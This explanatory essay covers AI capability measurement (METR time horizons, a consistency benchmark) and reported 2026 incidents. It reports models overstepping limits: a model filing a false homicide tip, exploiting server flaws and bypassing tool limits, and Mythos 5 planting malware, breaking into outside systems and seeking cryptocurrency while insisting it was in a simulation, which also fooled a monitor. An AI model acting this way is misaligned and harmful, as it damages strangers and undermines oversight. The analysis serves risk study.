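METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses capability as a length of time. It pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the human time at which the predicted chance is one half. The curve has roughly this form:

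$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 27 hours and $b$ is 1 (an invented value), the model has an 80 per cent chance of success on tasks that take a person 6 hours and 45 minutes. The chance reaches 99 per cent only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes or less. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring it accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

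METR's time horizon measures how hard a task a model can complete, not how long the model can run by itself. When models complete a task, they usually finish several times faster than people. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. A typical long task is more like repairing a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault. A rising horizon therefore shows that models can reach goals that require more interdependent steps. It doesn't measure how much of the world those goals affect or how many criteria they combine.

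In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. METR (2026) had earlier reported a doubling time of around 7 months for 2019 to 2025, or a little over threefold growth a year.

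The growth rate is better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, while plausible errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The human times are least reliable for long tasks, because in January 2026 METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

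The same proportional increase in task length can mean very different increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

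METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares estimates based on METR's data with figures from inside two AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Even so, OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Capability has grown quickly by both METR's and OpenAI's measures, but METR's curve doesn't show how long a real project an agent could carry out unaided.

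### Best performance and consistent performance

A model that can do hard things may still fail at easy ones. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that need no expertise, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They asked 18 models each question six times. From the results, they calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all.

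| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct | Questions failed on all four tries | Questions with mixed results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 5.8% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 16.4% | 31.0% |

Small differences between models on a single try become large when a model has to be right every time. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when every try must be right. Part of that gap comes from refusals, which count as failures. A company's larger models were generally more consistent than its smaller ones, with exceptions at Google and Anthropic.

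The last two columns are relevant to the dispute about coherence. The weakest model failed mostly on questions it sometimes got right. GPT-6.2 Astra hardly ever gave mixed results, so nearly all its errors were consistent. Hägele and colleagues likewise found that larger models' errors on easy questions vary less between attempts. But the consistent errors here seldom had anything to do with a goal. Across all the models, about three-quarters of wrong answers came from misreading an image.

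The percentages understate how well models would do on ordinary simple questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. A person working without tools correctly answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions, one from each group.

A dangerous system's unreliability offers less protection than it seems to. Small chances of error add up over a long task, but models that complete such tasks evidently correct many of their mistakes. The number of successes required also depends on the task. A firm that uses an agent to pay its suppliers needs every payment to be right, whereas an agent trying to get past a barrier may need to succeed only once. Every model in the study had at least a 98 per cent chance of getting one or more of the 16 answers right.

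### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of actions its models took on other organisations' systems. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that was supposed to require a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than security incidents it had disclosed earlier in the year.

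Most of the cases were forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Models in the laboratory also took shortcuts when the official procedure no longer worked.

The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, which was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form and wrote that it might have information about a case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

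The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, more than two months later, and called the delay "unacceptable". They found that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Harm of this kind doesn't require a powerful system. Here it came from a model with access to the open internet and a list of prohibitions that was missing one item, much like the omitted values in the mathematical models. A more capable model could have done better or worse. It might have realised that it shouldn't use a murder inquiry as a practice exercise. If it hadn't, it might have written a tip convincing enough for detectives to spend days on.

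### Break-ins during security tests

The incidents that Anthropic considered more severe mostly involved stronger models. In July 2026, the company disclosed that Claude models, including the powerful Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident to the three it had already described.

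In each test, Claude's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. It was told that there was no internet access, but not which systems it was allowed to attack. The usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off, as is normal in such tests.

Mythos 5 placed malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. It also looked for cryptocurrency to pay for something it needed. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic re-ran the model from various points in the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

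Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was part of the exercise because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, stopped its attack as soon as it realised the systems were real. That may have been luck, since it continued in most of the re-runs. However, it acknowledged its biased reasoning when Anthropic questioned it, which Mythos 5 did not do consistently, so two models of similar capability differed in how they treated the evidence.

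These cases provide evidence from long runs, which experiments on coherence lacked. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the models kept to one goal throughout. Mythos 5's search for money is a small example of seeking resources as a means to a goal, but Anthropic had given the models that goal. The company found no sign of other goals, coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight. The problems were "recklessness", its term for continuing with a task even when this could cause harm, and a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. The incidents therefore support the worry about persistent pursuit of a badly limited goal much more than the worry about a secret wish for power.

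Anthropic then recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so nobody knows how well the lower figure predicts their behaviour on the real internet.

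### Better behaviour and greater risk

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and how it behaved in tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports a total failure rate of 0.8 per cent for that model, down from 25.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. In programming tests that began with part of the model's response already written, Mythos Preview acted destructively 18 to 25 per cent of the time, compared with 40 to 48 per cent for Opus 4.6.

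Anthropic wrote in the card that this model was its best-aligned so far but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger, because clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs and those guides can take them to more remote places.

Expected harm is $N \times p \times H$, where $N$ is the number of tasks, $p$ is the propensity to cause an incident on each task, and $H$ is the average harm per incident. A fall in $p$ from 25.0 to 0.8 per cent divides it by about 31. If companies give the better model ten times as many tasks, and its abilities and permissions make an average incident four times as harmful, expected harm still rises by about 28 per cent. Those two multipliers are invented, and no developer has published real ones. Part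 of the added risk comes from people's decisions about which tasks and permissions to give the model, which they could make differently.

Low rates can also add up to many incidents. Anthropic's monitoring found that Mythos Preview circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of its responses. Over 100 million responses, that could mean almost 10,000 cases, most of them presumably trivial.

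The improvement wasn't steady. Mythos 5 came after Mythos Preview but performed unusually badly on tests of recklessness and biased reasoning, and Mythos 5.1 then did better. Anthropic could not identify a single cause, but found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning. Capability rose over this period while the propensity for these behaviors rose and then fell, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that capability determines propensity.

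Unlike system cards, risk reports assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. In a pilot report on its models from the summer of 2025, Anthropic argued that they did not pose a significant risk of "sabotage", meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large international group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It also concluded that systems were improving in relevant capabilities, such as working autonomously, and warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities from evaluators.

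That report appeared in February 2026, before the summer's disclosures. The break-ins show that a model can do serious damage to strangers without escaping its developer's control. They don't refute the report, because Anthropic could stop its models at any time.

### Why incident counts are hard to interpret

The number of incidents that developers report depends on how much people use AI, how often it misbehaves and how often somebody notices:

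$$\text{reported incidents} = N \times p \times q$$

where $q$ is the share of incidents that developers detect and disclose. Suppose that in one year agents perform a million tasks, misbehave on 1 in 10,000 and get caught 20 per cent of the time, which makes 20 reports. The next year they perform ten million tasks, misbehave on 1 in 50,000 and get caught 80 per cent of the time, which makes 160. Reports have risen eightfold, although the agents have become five times less likely to misbehave. The true number of incidents has doubled, from 100 to 200.

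All three quantities changed in 2026. Anthropic's fourth break-in happened in January, but the company found it only in August, after its first search had missed some relevant records. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. Better detection will produce more reports for a while even if models improve. Detection can also fail for the most serious cases. When one of Anthropic's new monitors examined the Mythos 5 incident, it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

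Rates are also hard to compare, because they depend on how many opportunities a model had. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and found six that involved a break-in, or 0.004 per cent. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of the institute's 43 runs, or 21 per cent. In the simulated replication, the rate of severely harmful actions was about 80 per cent. The rates differ so much because the searches covered different models and situations, and none of them is the rate for ordinary use.

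Most of the record also comes from companies describing their own products. A company that looks harder and discloses more will appear to have worse models than one that keeps quiet. Companies can also misjudge their own cases. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to operational failures, but it withdrew that description in September because it had relied too heavily on the model's stated beliefs. Outside scrutiny helps, as the British tests did, and METR has agreed to investigate the break-ins independently. But outsiders may be unable to publish what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but the company removed from it most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

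No existential catastrophe has happened, so there is no rate of existential catastrophe to estimate. ChatGPT brought chatbots into wide use about four years ago. If the risk had been the same every year, four years without a catastrophe would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only an annual risk above about 53 per cent. Constant risk is also an unrealistic assumption, because systems have changed enormously in that time.

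The frequency of false tips and break-ins can be used to estimate the risk of a permanent loss of control only if such a catastrophe would be a larger version of the same events. Earthquakes meet this condition. Those of magnitude 5 are about ten times as common as those of magnitude 6, and the pattern holds over a wide range because small and large earthquakes have the same cause. If the threshold reading is right, a permanent loss of control would not be a larger version of the small incidents, and they could become rarer every year without making it less likely.
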